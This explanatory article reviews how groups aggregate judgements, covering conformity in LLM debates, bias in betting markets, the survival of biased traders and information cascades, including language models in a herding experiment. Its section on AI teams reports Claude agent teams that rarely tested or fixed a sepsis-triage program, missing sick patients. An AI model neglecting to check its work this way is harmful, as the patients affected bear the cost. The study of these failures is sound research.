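Developers use group discussion to get better answers from AI. In a typical debate, several language-model agents answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds. Developers hope for something like "truth wins", in which one agent finds the right solution and the others recognise it.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured something close to the agents' decision scheme. They controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The agent's final answer was right 6% of the time with no correct peers, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. This pattern is much closer to majority rule than to a "truth wins" scheme.

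Majorities also sway agents on matters of opinion. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 debates in which models argued about subjects such as basic income and the death penalty before a supposedly neutral agent. In one set of debates between equally large models, the neutral agent sided with the proponents in 64% of turns when they outnumbered the opponents two to one, and in 39% when they were outnumbered. But when one large model faced two small ones, the agent sided with the large model in 66% of turns when it argued for the motion and 58% when it argued against. The side with more models also made more arguments, so we can't tell whether the number of models or the extra arguments swayed the agent.

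Repeated rounds can compound this influence. Maya Okawa models the process in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* with an equation that physicists developed for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Let m be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing B. In a large group of identical agents, m in the next round is

tanh[(c × m + h)/T]

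where c is the pull of the other agents, h is the model's own lean towards A, and T is the randomness in its answers. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

With a slight lean of h = 0.05 and T = 1, agents that answer alone choose A about 52.5% of the time. Repeated rounds raise this to 55% with a weak pull of c = 0.5, and to 94% with a pull of c = 1.5. Keeping c at 1.5 but doubling T to 2 lowers it to 55%.

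The outcome depends on c/T, the *feedback gain*, which measures how much further the aggregate moves in the same direction after moving by one unit. If the gain is below 1, each round adds less than the round before, and a small lean ends up 1/(1 − c/T) times as large. If it is above 1, even a tiny lean grows until nearly all the agents agree. This threshold is sharp only in very large groups. In debates with three to ten agents, the change from mild bias to near-unanimity is gradual as the gain rises.

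Okawa tested the model by giving agents adjustable preferences between two letters and asking them to assign tasks to Jane or John. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's output is, and a low setting turned weak preferences into near-unanimous ones. More realistic tasks gave similar results. Ten agents building investment portfolios converged on American shares, and panels of six agents judging answers from two models came to favour their own model's. At a temperature of 0.1, the consensus formed within one or two rounds. At low temperatures, the portfolios also earned less and the judges agreed less often with human raters.

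Varying the temperature does not isolate conformity, because it also changes the individual bias. If the choice comes down to one word, a model that picks A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it about 98% of the time at 0.1, even with no peers involved. The bias in the realistic tasks did grow after the first round, so interaction had some effect. But Okawa's estimates of conformity from the Jane and John task were negative for the GPT models, meaning that these models tended to move away from the others. For those models at least, low randomness may explain more of the consensus than peer pressure does.

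Mixing different agents weakens the effect. Different models respond to the group at different points, so their combined response is less steep. As Okawa varied the preference given to the agents, m ended between −0.7 and 0.5 in groups of three copies of one model, and between −0.5 and 0.2 in groups with one agent from each of three model families. Giving copies of one model slightly different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on both realistic tasks.

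### Does debate improve the answers?

The researchers who popularised these debates in 2023 found that they improved reasoning. But agents in a debate both reconsider their answers and read their peers' reasoning, and either could have caused the improvement. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested the two separately by running teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on hard mathematics and science questions. The agents read their peers' reasoning in one condition, reconsidered their own answers alone in another, and read reasoning about unrelated problems in a third.

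Debate was no more accurate than having each agent reconsider alone, and sometimes less, while using 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. In the worst configuration, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. Agents conformed a lot even when each was shown only two peers. For up to 32% of problems, at least one agent had produced the correct answer but the team voted for a different one. That share would be zero under "truth wins", where a group adopts the correct answer whenever any member has it.

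The models in that study had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and no assigned roles. Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a larger but now old model, and broke down the reasons agents changed their answers. Five agents answered 4,900 questions. On the questions where they disagreed, each agent then answered again in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their reasoning as well. This gave 5,200 cases.

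| What the agent did | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer even when alone (instability) | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Changed only after seeing peers' answers (conformity) | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Changed only after reading peers' reasoning (persuasion) | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |

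More than a third of the agents' answers changed when the agents reconsidered them without any influence, so counting every change in a debate as conformity would greatly overstate how often agents conform. Conformity was still common. Of the answers that survived reconsideration, 29% changed once the agent saw its peers' answers, without their arguments. Persuasion moved slightly more agents from right answers to wrong ones than from wrong to right.

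Some evidence here also favours debate. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 37% of the time at first, 42% after reconsidering alone and 46% after reading their peers' reasoning. When a peer had the correct answer, agents switched to it more readily than they abandoned correct answers of their own. With full reasoning, the rates were 40% and 32%, after adjusting for how many peers agreed with the agent. However, of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no peer with the correct answer.

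Debate improved the majority vote no more than reconsideration alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority answer was right 76.2% of the time before any second round and 77.35% of the time after either reconsideration or full debate. Compared with reconsideration alone, debate corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more text. The better-informed individuals apparently improved on questions where the majority was already right, or where too few switched to the right answer to change the majority.

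A plausible explanation can make agents more likely to adopt a wrong answer. Hao and colleagues tested cases they had selected because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. When a single peer gave a wrong answer without reasons, 64% of agents adopted it, and 87% did when the peer added a specific but false argument. Two other models were harder to mislead, but they also adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with the false argument. Telling the agents most likely to switch to stay independent didn't raise accuracy, because it prevented switches to correct answers as well as to wrong ones.

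Choi, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found that agents deferred to peers far more often than they clung to their own views. They suggest removing the labels that show who said what, including which answer is the agent's own, and found that this reduced the bias. Anonymity should make an agent judge its own answer and a peer's on more equal terms. It doesn't supply a correct answer when no agent has one, so checking answers independently still seems the more promising use of extra computing.

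### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Debating agents all look at the same question, but when a team divides up a job, each agent sees mainly its own part. A bias can then appear even if no agent persuades another. *Aligning AI Teams*, by Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues, studies this by comparing single Claude agents with teams of the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both, so they had to decide which to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest cost $500 each, which brought the average to $1,445 even with no unnecessary treatments.

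Each team had a manager, which split the job into eight pieces, and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the other two. Greater capability didn't consistently widen the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

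These comparisons measure bias against the single agent's own choice, so the individual bias is zero by definition and the team creates the bias. Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, which psychologists know from bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Compared with single agents, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. Each agent stuck to its assignment, which is usually what a developer wants, but here it left no one responsible for the result.

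Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The difference was 4 points among runs that were alike in whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because runs that differ in testing may differ in other ways. The measurement also has a weakness, because another Claude model judged the agents' actions from the transcripts knowing how each run had turned out, though it had to support every positive judgement with a quotation. Teams showed the same lapses on the news task, but these accounted for the gap less clearly.

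Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't consistently help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, largely by restoring the testing and fixing. A safety document written by the manager helped a little. It barely changed how often anyone tested the program, but seems to have made each programmer more cautious.

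Combining the two was the most reliable remedy. On the sepsis task, it made teams about as safe as a single agent that had been told it was responsible for safety. On the news task, it brought teams of every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent. An independent ethics lead had a similar effect in teams writing consulting proposals. All the models came from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether teams built from other companies' models neglect the same checks.

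## Who carries weight: confidence, self-selection and wealth

An average or a majority vote counts everybody equally, but markets and most real committees don't. People who doubt their judgement can stay out of a market or keep quiet in a meeting, and someone with ten times as much money can place a bet ten times as large. The outcome is a weighted sum of individual judgements, and it is less biased than the average member if the biased members participate less.

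Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, study this with the kind of betting found at racetracks, where the winners share all the money staked. Ten people answer a question, and each can then stake up to 100 points on their own answer. The price of a claim on the right answer is

Σxᵢbᵢ / Σbᵢ

where bᵢ is person i's stake (not a bias, as in the earlier formulas), and xᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

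Suppose four of the ten are right. If everyone stakes the same amount, the price is 0.40, the share of right answers. If those who are right stake 80 and the others stake 40, the price is 320/560, or 0.57. If the stakes are reversed, the price is 160/640, or 0.25. An unbiased group would produce a price of 1, so the same ten answers can give an aggregate bias of 0.60, 0.43 or 0.75. Self-selection changes the price by the covariance between being right and stake size, divided by the average stake.

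People have a reason to stake more when they are sure. At a price of 0.57, a stake of 80 points returns 140 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. This helps the group only if the people who feel sure are right.

### Fifteen biases, three institutions

Enke and colleagues tested this online with 2,153 participants and 15 problems known to produce biased answers. After solving a problem, most participants joined nine others in one of three institutions. Some placed bets as above. Others bid in an auction, where the five highest bidders paid their bids and received 100 points if their answers were right. The rest voted in a committee. Each member could cast up to 100 votes for their own answer, and everyone earned more if a larger share of the votes went to the right one. A separate group did not join an institution and only reported how sure they were of each answer.

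Participants gave the right answer 28% of the time. In the betting markets, they staked an average of 65 points when they were right and 47 when they were wrong, and the auctions and committees showed similar gaps. Some of the difference probably comes from easy problems, on which people did better and felt surer. Still, all three institutions reduced bias on average.

The effect of self-selection varied widely between biases. It filtered out much of the tendency to underestimate compound growth and many of the mistakes people make when reasoning several steps ahead. It barely affected base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is to begin with) or correlation neglect. It made the winner's curse worse. In that problem, people bid too much for a company because they forget that the seller will accept only if the bid is at least what the company is worth.

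A bias that shrank in one institution nearly always shrank in the others, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 between institutions. This suggests that how much a bias shrinks depends on the bias itself. But Enke and colleagues deliberately made the three institutions alike, each with a single choice on a slider, so markets with repeated trading and feedback might differ more.

The biases differ mainly in their *confidence-performance correlation*, which measures how closely people's certainty tracks whether they are right. It ranged from −0.13, for failing to see that extreme results are partly luck, to 0.39, for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Across the 15 problems, this measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the amount of filtering when different people supplied the two measurements. When the same people supplied both, the correlation was 0.91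 in the paper's introduction and 0.93 in its results section.

Enke and colleagues asked 38 researchers, most of them behavioural or experimental economists, to forecast the effect of the auction on seven of the biases. The researchers ranked the biases in roughly the right order, but they underestimated the differences between them. They also overestimated how much the auction would help and how much more confident people would be when they were right than when they were wrong. Economists who assume that confused people will stay out of the market are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

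A plausible explanation for some of the variation is that a tempting wrong answer leaves people confident in their mistake, whereas people lost in a complicated calculation know they are lost. Enke and colleagues found some support for this when they measured temptation by how often wrong answers coincided, but they could apply the measure to only nine problems and the results were noisy.

### Why average overconfidence matters less

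Participants were overconfident on all 15 problems. Self-selection can still work, because it depends on differences in confidence between people. If every bidder in the auction becomes more confident and bids ten points more, the same five people win. In the betting example, adding 20 points to every stake lowers the price from 0.57 to 0.53, which is still well above 0.40.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose all ten bettors know that 40% of people get the question right, and each is 40% sure of their own answer. The bettors are not overconfident on average, but they all stake the same amount, so the price stays at 0.40. In the experiment, average overconfidence had a weak negative correlation with filtering (about −0.3) that was not statistically significant.

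Self-selection also fails when nobody has the right answer, because every x in the formula is then 0 and no set of stakes can help. When 10% of people can solve a problem, about 35% of randomly formed groups of ten contain nobody who has solved it. Weighting the votes of a panel of language models by their stated confidence has the same limit. Even perfectly calibrated confidence could not have corrected the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong. The weights also don't help if the models are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

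More accurate prices don't necessarily make everyone better off. Someone who stays out of an insurance market because the policies are confusing doesn't distort its prices, but has no insurance.

### Deciding whose answer to copy

People also give weight to an answer by copying it. Whether they copy it depends on how sure they are of their own answer and how good the other one looks to them. In *Social Learning, Behavioral Biases and Group Outcomes*, Amelio (2024) calls the difference between these two judgments "relative confidence" and tests its effect with 1,700 people on ten of the same problems.

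In the main condition, 300 people gave an answer and said how sure they were. Each then saw a different answer from another participant, estimated the chance that it was right, and could switch to it. People who had answered correctly saw a wrong answer, and the rest saw the right one. Amelio corrected the results for this arrangement, because in ordinary life people see right answers only as often as others give them.

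Seeing another answer reduced four of the biases, increased four and made no significant difference to two. The share of right answers changed by anywhere from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 12. The table compares some of these results with the effects of self-selection.

| Bias | Self-selection (Enke and colleagues) | Seeing another answer (Amelio) |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating compound growth | Large reduction | Reduction |
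| Falling for trick questions | Reduction | Reduction |
| Gambler's fallacy | Reduction | Reduction |
| Correlation neglect | Little change | Increase (see below) |
| Overlooking luck in extreme results | No reduction | Increase |
| Winner's curse | Increase | No significant change |

Amelio's paper contradicts itself on correlation neglect, which it counts among the biases that grew but later describes as improving in the same condition.

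On the problem about luck, 7% of participants switched to the right answer and 10% abandoned it. More generally, copying helped when people with the right answer had higher relative confidence than people with the wrong one, and did harm when theirs was lower. People's confidence in their own answers predicted the result less well.

On the trick questions, many people gave the tempting wrong answer but recognised the right one when they saw it, much as in groups where "truth wins". They were too confident only until they saw a better answer. Copying helped with these questions and with a problem about packing the most valuable items into a limited space. These were the only two problems that let people check one answer directly against another, which may be why copying helped, though two problems are too few to establish this.

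Larger groups strengthened both effects. Amelio put 1,200 people into groups of four, in which two members started with the right answer and two with a wrong one, and let them see one another's answers and confidence for three rounds. On the problem about luck, about 15% of groups became unanimously wrong, and another 30% had only one member left with the right answer. On the trick questions, no group became unanimously wrong, and only about 2% had just one member left with the right answer.

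### Do biased traders lose their money?

Traders' judgements carry more weight in a market as their wealth grows, as with Yan's optimist and pessimist. Milton Friedman is usually credited with the argument that biased traders lose their money and drop out. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) say this credit is mistaken and use a simple market to show how the argument works.

In each period, either event A or event B happens, and traders buy claims that pay out if one of them does. All traders save the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the two claims according to how likely they think each event is. The price of a claim on A is then

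Σrᵢpᵢ

where rᵢ is trader i's share of total wealth and pᵢ is the probability that trader i gives to A. It is a weighted average, like the betting price, but with wealth as the weight.

Suppose the true chance of A is 50%. One trader knows this, another believes the chance is 60%, and they start out equally rich, so the price is 0.55. Each A multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the biased trader's by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each B multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. One A and one B therefore raise the ratio by about 4%. After 50 of each, the accurate trader is 7.7 times as rich as the biased one, and the price is 0.51.

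The argument holds here, but a trader with a small bias falls behind slowly. A trader who believes the chance is 52% would take about 2,550 periods to fall as far behind as the other trader does in 100, because a bias one fifth as large costs about one twenty-fifth as much per period.

Patience matters as well as accuracy. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

ln βᵢ − Iᵢ

Here βᵢ is how much the trader values consumption next period compared with now, and Iᵢ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses nearly everything. For the trader who believes the probability is 60%, I is 0.020. If that trader has a β of 0.98 and the accurate trader has a β of 0.95, their indices are −0.041 and −0.051. The biased trader ends up with nearly all the wealth because they save more, and the price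 moves from 0.55, when the two were equally rich, to 0.60, which is twice as far from the truth.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that when people can trade claims on every possible event (complete markets), only beliefs and patience determine who survives. If everyone is equally patient, the market favours those who learn from experience by the rules of probability, provided they haven't ruled out the truth from the start. The analysis also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

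The conclusion can fail when markets are incomplete. This matters because real markets have no claims on most future events. A trader who overrates an investment may also put more money into it, and *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?* (Kendall and Oprea, 2018) cites theoretical work in which such over-investment allows biased traders to survive.

### When the most accurate trader is still wrong

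Even when selection works as intended, it can undo the benefits of averaging. Suppose again that A has a 50% chance, and that one trader believes the chance is 60% while another, equally patient, believes it is 35%. While they are equally rich, their errors largely offset each other and the price is 0.475. But the first trader's belief is closer to the truth, so that trader ends up with nearly all the wealth. The price then approaches 0.60, and its error grows from 0.025 to almost 0.10.

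Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, find that traders can avoid this if they pay some attention to the market. In their model, a trader's belief is

(1 − α) × market consensus + α × own opinion

where α is between 0 and 1. If at least two traders with opposite biases give the consensus enough weight, both can survive, and the consensus becomes more accurate than any trader's own opinion. When it drifts towards one trader's bias, the other tends to gain wealth and pull it back. The closer such traders come to relying on the consensus alone, the closer it gets to the truth. But this depends on their biases having opposite signs. If every trader overestimates the chance of A, no distribution of wealth among them can produce the right price.

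### Getting rich by taking too much risk

An accurate trader need not be trying to get as rich as possible. Most people would accept a lower return for a safer investment, so a bias that makes someone take more risk can also make them richer. Ignoring any effect on prices, an investor's wealth grows in the long run by approximately

fm − f²σ²/2

a year more than it would at the interest rate, where f is the fraction of wealth in shares, m is their expected return above the interest rate, and σ is their volatility.

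Suppose m is 6% and σ is 20%. A cautious investor who knows this might put half their money into shares, which gives extra growth of 2.5% a year. An equally cautious investor who thinks σ is only 14% would estimate the variance at about half its true value, and so put in all their money, for extra growth of 4% a year. After 50 years, the biased investor would be about twice as rich as the accurate one. But an investor whose bias led them to borrow enough to hold three times their wealth in shares would have no extra growth.

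*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) showed that traders who misjudge risk in this way can come to hold most of the wealth with probability close to one, even though they take excessive risks and spend more. The result assumes that the biased traders don't affect prices.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) show in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that biased traders can move prices even when they have very little money, so losing their wealth doesn't necessarily end their influence.

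In the paper's simplest example, a share will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, with higher dividends more likely. Investors who dislike risk price it at 0.50, compared with 1 for a bond that is certain to pay 1. Another trader then buys a claim that pays 99% of the dividend if it is below 0.01, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a small fixed amount otherwise. The claim takes only about 3% of total wealth, but it lowers the share's price to about 0.25. A trader with 0.3% of the wealth can have the same effect by concentrating on even rarer outcomes.

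This happens because the other investors would be left with almost nothing in the worst outcomes. Protection against those outcomes, which the bond provides and the share does not, becomes extremely valuable to them. A small bet on a disaster can therefore change the price a lot.

The effect can also last. In a longer version of the model, Kogan and colleagues pair an accurate trader with a pessimist who expects dividends to grow by 0.5% per period when they grow by 5%. By period 150 of 400, the accurate trader almost certainly has nearly all the wealth. But for a wide range of dividends, the share still offers about three times as much return per unit of risk as it would in a market without the pessimist.

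If both traders are somewhat more averse to risk, an optimist who expects growth anywhere between 5% and 9.5% outlasts the accurate trader, who eventually loses nearly all their wealth. However, the traders in this model consume nothing until the end, which removes one way that biased people lose wealth relative to accurate ones.

In a later, more general paper, Kogan and colleagues prove that biased traders do disappear if either the economy's resources or people's relative aversion to risk stays within limits, and that this result doesn't extend much further. They also find that a trader's effect on prices depends on how volatile traders' shares of consumption are, rather than on their size.

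## Choosing in sequence: herding on earlier choices

Going first gives a person's judgement extra weight, as confidence and wealth do. When people choose one after another and can see the earlier choices, the first few may decide all the later ones. *Herding* means following others' choices instead of one's own information, and it is often sensible.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) built the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose farmers decide one at a time whether to plant a new seed that is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer has run a small private trial, which gives the right answer with probability 0.7. Each farmer sees the neighbours' choices but not their trial results. All the farmers reason correctly and toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

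Ann chooses first and follows the result of her trial, so everyone can work out that result from her choice. Bob chooses next. If his result agrees with Ann's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose that Ann and Bob both plant the new seed, but Carol's trial favours the old one. Carol knows that Ann's trial favoured the new seed. Bob's probably did too, although he may have tossed a coin. Their two choices make it 75% likely that the new seed is better, and Carol's own trial lowers this only to 57%, so she plants the new seed too.

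Carol would have planted the new seed whatever her trial showed, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he also plants it regardless of his own trial, and so does everyone after him. This is an *information cascade*, a run of choices in which each agent rationally ignores its own information because of what earlier agents did. Even if a thousand farmers plant the new seed, their choices are no better evidence than Ann's and Bob's alone.

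If Ann and Bob choose differently, Carol can tell that their trials disagreed. She then follows her own trial, as if she were the first to choose.

### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose the new seed really is better. After two farmers, there are three possibilities:

- Both plant it. Either both trials are right, or Ann's is right, Bob's is wrong and the coin favours the new seed: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595.
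- Both reject it. Either both trials are wrong, or Ann's is wrong, Bob's is right and the coin favours the old seed: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195.
- They choose differently, with the remaining probability of 0.21, and the process starts again with Carol.

A cascade almost always forms quickly. The chance that ten farmers get through without one is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. The chance that it is a wrong one is

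0.195/(0.595 + 0.195) = 0.247

More generally, if each signal (private piece of evidence) is right with probability p, the cascade is right with probability

p(p + 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)]

A farmer who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so a late farmer gains only about five percentage points from watching the whole village. Most of the village's trial results stay private. If the farmers shared them, the majority of nine trials would be right 90% of the time, and the majority of 101 would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

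No farmer in this model is biased. The errors in their trials are independent and they reason correctly from the evidence, yet the group is still wrong a quarter of the time. The cascade turns independent errors into perfectly correlated ones. Over many different seeds, wrong cascades would go in each direction equally often, but on any one seed the village would look just like a population with a strong shared bias.

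A cascade can also magnify a shared bias that is too weak to matter when people choose alone. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), which develops the same idea independently, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone starts out believing A has a 51% chance of being better. Of their private signals, 99 favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so they fall back on the initial belief and choose A too. Everyone after them does the same, even though the signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

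Suppose the 51% is only a slight prejudice, and the two restaurants are in fact equally likely to be better. If signals are right 70% of the time, people choosing alone follow their signals and pick A half the time, so their choices are unbiased. But in a queue, the prejudice breaks every tie, and the crowd ends up at A 63% of the time.

### Breaking a cascade

A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little more can end it. If an agricultural institute published one contrary trial, no more reliable than a farmer's own, the next farmer would go back to following their own result. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public information when signals are right 75% of the time. Without it, the population ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten per thousand.

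A group can do worse when the first person to choose is better informed. If Ann's trial is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob should always copy her, and so should everybody after him. The whole village then relies on Ann's trial and is right 71% of the time, instead of 75%. Letting the best-informed person speak last avoids this. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts do something similar.

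The model's clean result also depends on people having only a few options. If farmers could choose what fraction of their land to plant with the new seed, small differences in their evidence would usually lead to small differences in how much they planted, so later farmers could keep learning from earlier ones.

### Overconfidence helps, and double-counting harms

Suppose Bob slightly overrates his own trial, and the others know this. When his trial conflicts with Ann's choice, he now follows his trial instead of tossing a coin. He is no less likely to pick the better seed, because the evidence favours neither. But Carol can now infer his result from his choice, so the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 25% to 19%. If every farmer has this slight bias, the chance falls to 16%. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude more generally that a bias towards one's own information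 can make a group more accurate.

A stronger bias helps later farmers more but hurts the farmers who have it. If farmers follow their own trials until one option is three choices ahead, only about 7% of cascades are wrong. But a farmer who sticks with a contrary trial when the other option is two choices ahead is wrong 70% of the time.

Treating earlier choices as independent evidence makes a wrong cascade much harder to break. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin analysed this mistake in 2010. Suppose ten farmers in a row have planted the new seed. Someone who takes this for ten separate trial results will be 99.98% sure that the seed is better, when the true probability is still 75%. In this simple model the mistake changes people's confidence but not their choices. However, it would now take nine contrary public trials, rather than one, before the next farmer's own result could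 affect the choice again.

The mistake does more damage when people announce how sure they are instead of making a yes-or-no choice. Farmers who reasoned correctly would then combine all their trials and converge on the truth. But suppose Carol adds up Ann's opinion, Bob's opinion and her own result. Bob's opinion already includes Ann's trial, so Carol counts that trial twice. Dan counts it four times, and the count doubles with each new person. The tenth person counts Ann's trial 256 times, giving it as much weight as the other nine trials combined. Eyster and Rabin showed that people who reason like this can become certain of a wrong answer, and can even do worse on average than if they had never watched anyone.

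### Experiments on people

*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) credits Anderson and Holt (1997) with the first experiment to document information cascades. They used two urns, one with twice as many balls of one kind as of the other, and one with the proportions reversed. Participants each drew a ball in private from the same urn, then announced in turn which urn they thought it was. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

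Later experiments showed that people join cascades less readily than the model predicts. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from 13 of these experiments. When participants would have done better to go against their own signal, they still followed it more than half the time. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was wrong passed two to one, whereas a rational person would do so as soon as the odds passed even. In the farming example, the odds against Carol's trial are only about 1.3 to 1, so a typical participant in her place would have followed the trial. Later studies cited in *Learning Through Imitation* found a smaller effect, or found it only when people's signals conflicted with others' choices.

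So the average participant's bias makes their own choices somewhat worse but helps those who choose later. People still herd, however. In one experiment cited in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, traders from the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' wrong choices against their own signals. The survey also cites evidence that patients refuse good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

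### What a flexible price changes

Unlike the seed, which costs the same however many farmers have planted it, a share gets more expensive as people buy it. The rising price removes the simplest kind of cascade.

Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and each trader has a signal that is right 70% of the time. A dealer sets the price at the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far. Two purchases in a row raise it from 50 to 84. The next trader has a bad signal. Two good signals and one bad one make the asset worth 70 on average, so the trader sells at 84. If the price had stayed at 50, the trader would have ignored the bad signal and bought, as Carol did.

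The price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so a trader's only extra information is their own signal, and they can expect to profit by trading on it. Every trade then reveals a new signal, and the price moves towards the true value. Prices can still differ from the true value for other reasons, such as when people buy an asset only to resell it.

Herding becomes profitable again if the dealer is unsure whether the traders know anything. Suppose there is only a 15% chance that an event has changed the asset's value, and that people trade at random if no event has happened. The dealer then treats most purchases as noise, so two purchases raise the price only to 58. Traders who have received a signal know that the event happened and that nearly all the earlier trades came from informed people, so even those with a bad signal value the asset at 69 and buy. This kind of herding is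 temporary, because the price keeps rising until traders act on their private signals again.

In a study published in 2009, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested both versions with 32 finance professionals in London. In the version with a fully responsive price, following one's signal is always best, but participants chose to do so for both possible signals in only 46% of decisions. In 19%, they chose the same trade, either buying or selling, for both signals. In the version where herding could be profitable, these figures were 51% and 12%.

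### Language models in the professionals' experiment

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, ran the same experiment on four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro). The agents had to say what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. The table shows the average share of each kind of decision across the four models.

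| Decision | People, responsive price | Models, responsive price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Buy, or sell, whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade, whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

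In Hansen and Lee's summary, models made "rational" decisions 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people, and cascades occurred in 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% of people's. The 20% fits the first version better than the second. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI trading could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the responsive price, Llama 3 followed both signals in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 did so in only 37% and Nova Pro in 38%, both less often than people. These two models often chose not to trade on one of the signals.

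The word "rational" also overstates how well the models reasoned, because they avoided herding mostly by ignoring what other traders had done. In one round of the slow-price version, four of the six previous traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. The asset's expected value was then 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was right either way. Claude 3.7 considered only the accuracy of its own signal, which gave values of 70 and 30, so it chose to sell on a bad signal.

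All the models' cascades went against the crowd, and the same mistake explains them. When the responsive price fell to about 16 after a run of sales, some agents still valued the asset at 30, so they bought even on a bad signal.

In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) also fixed the price at 50, which recreates the farmers' problem. The models followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have been better in about a third of them. This is an extreme form of the stubbornness that Weizsäcker found in people. It does little harm in a market, where the dealer combines the information from everyone's trades, but when nobody combines it, each agent is only as accurate as its own signal.

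A simulation of 100 trading rounds with the slow price illustrates the trade-off. The price converged on the true value when all traders followed their own signals. When they all maximised expected profit instead, herding whenever that was more profitable, the price error usually shrank faster, but some runs got stuck in a wrong cascade, so the average error never reached zero.

### When models do follow others

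Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding was the best choice. In the slow-price version, the models herded in 47% of decisions, up from none, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Training trading agents to maximise profit might therefore bring herding back.

Personas had less effect. Telling the models to act like a typical human, a professional trader or a robo-adviser produced no herding with the responsive price. The "typical human" persona, which the prompt described as partly driven by greed and fear, followed its signals most often, in 90% of decisions.

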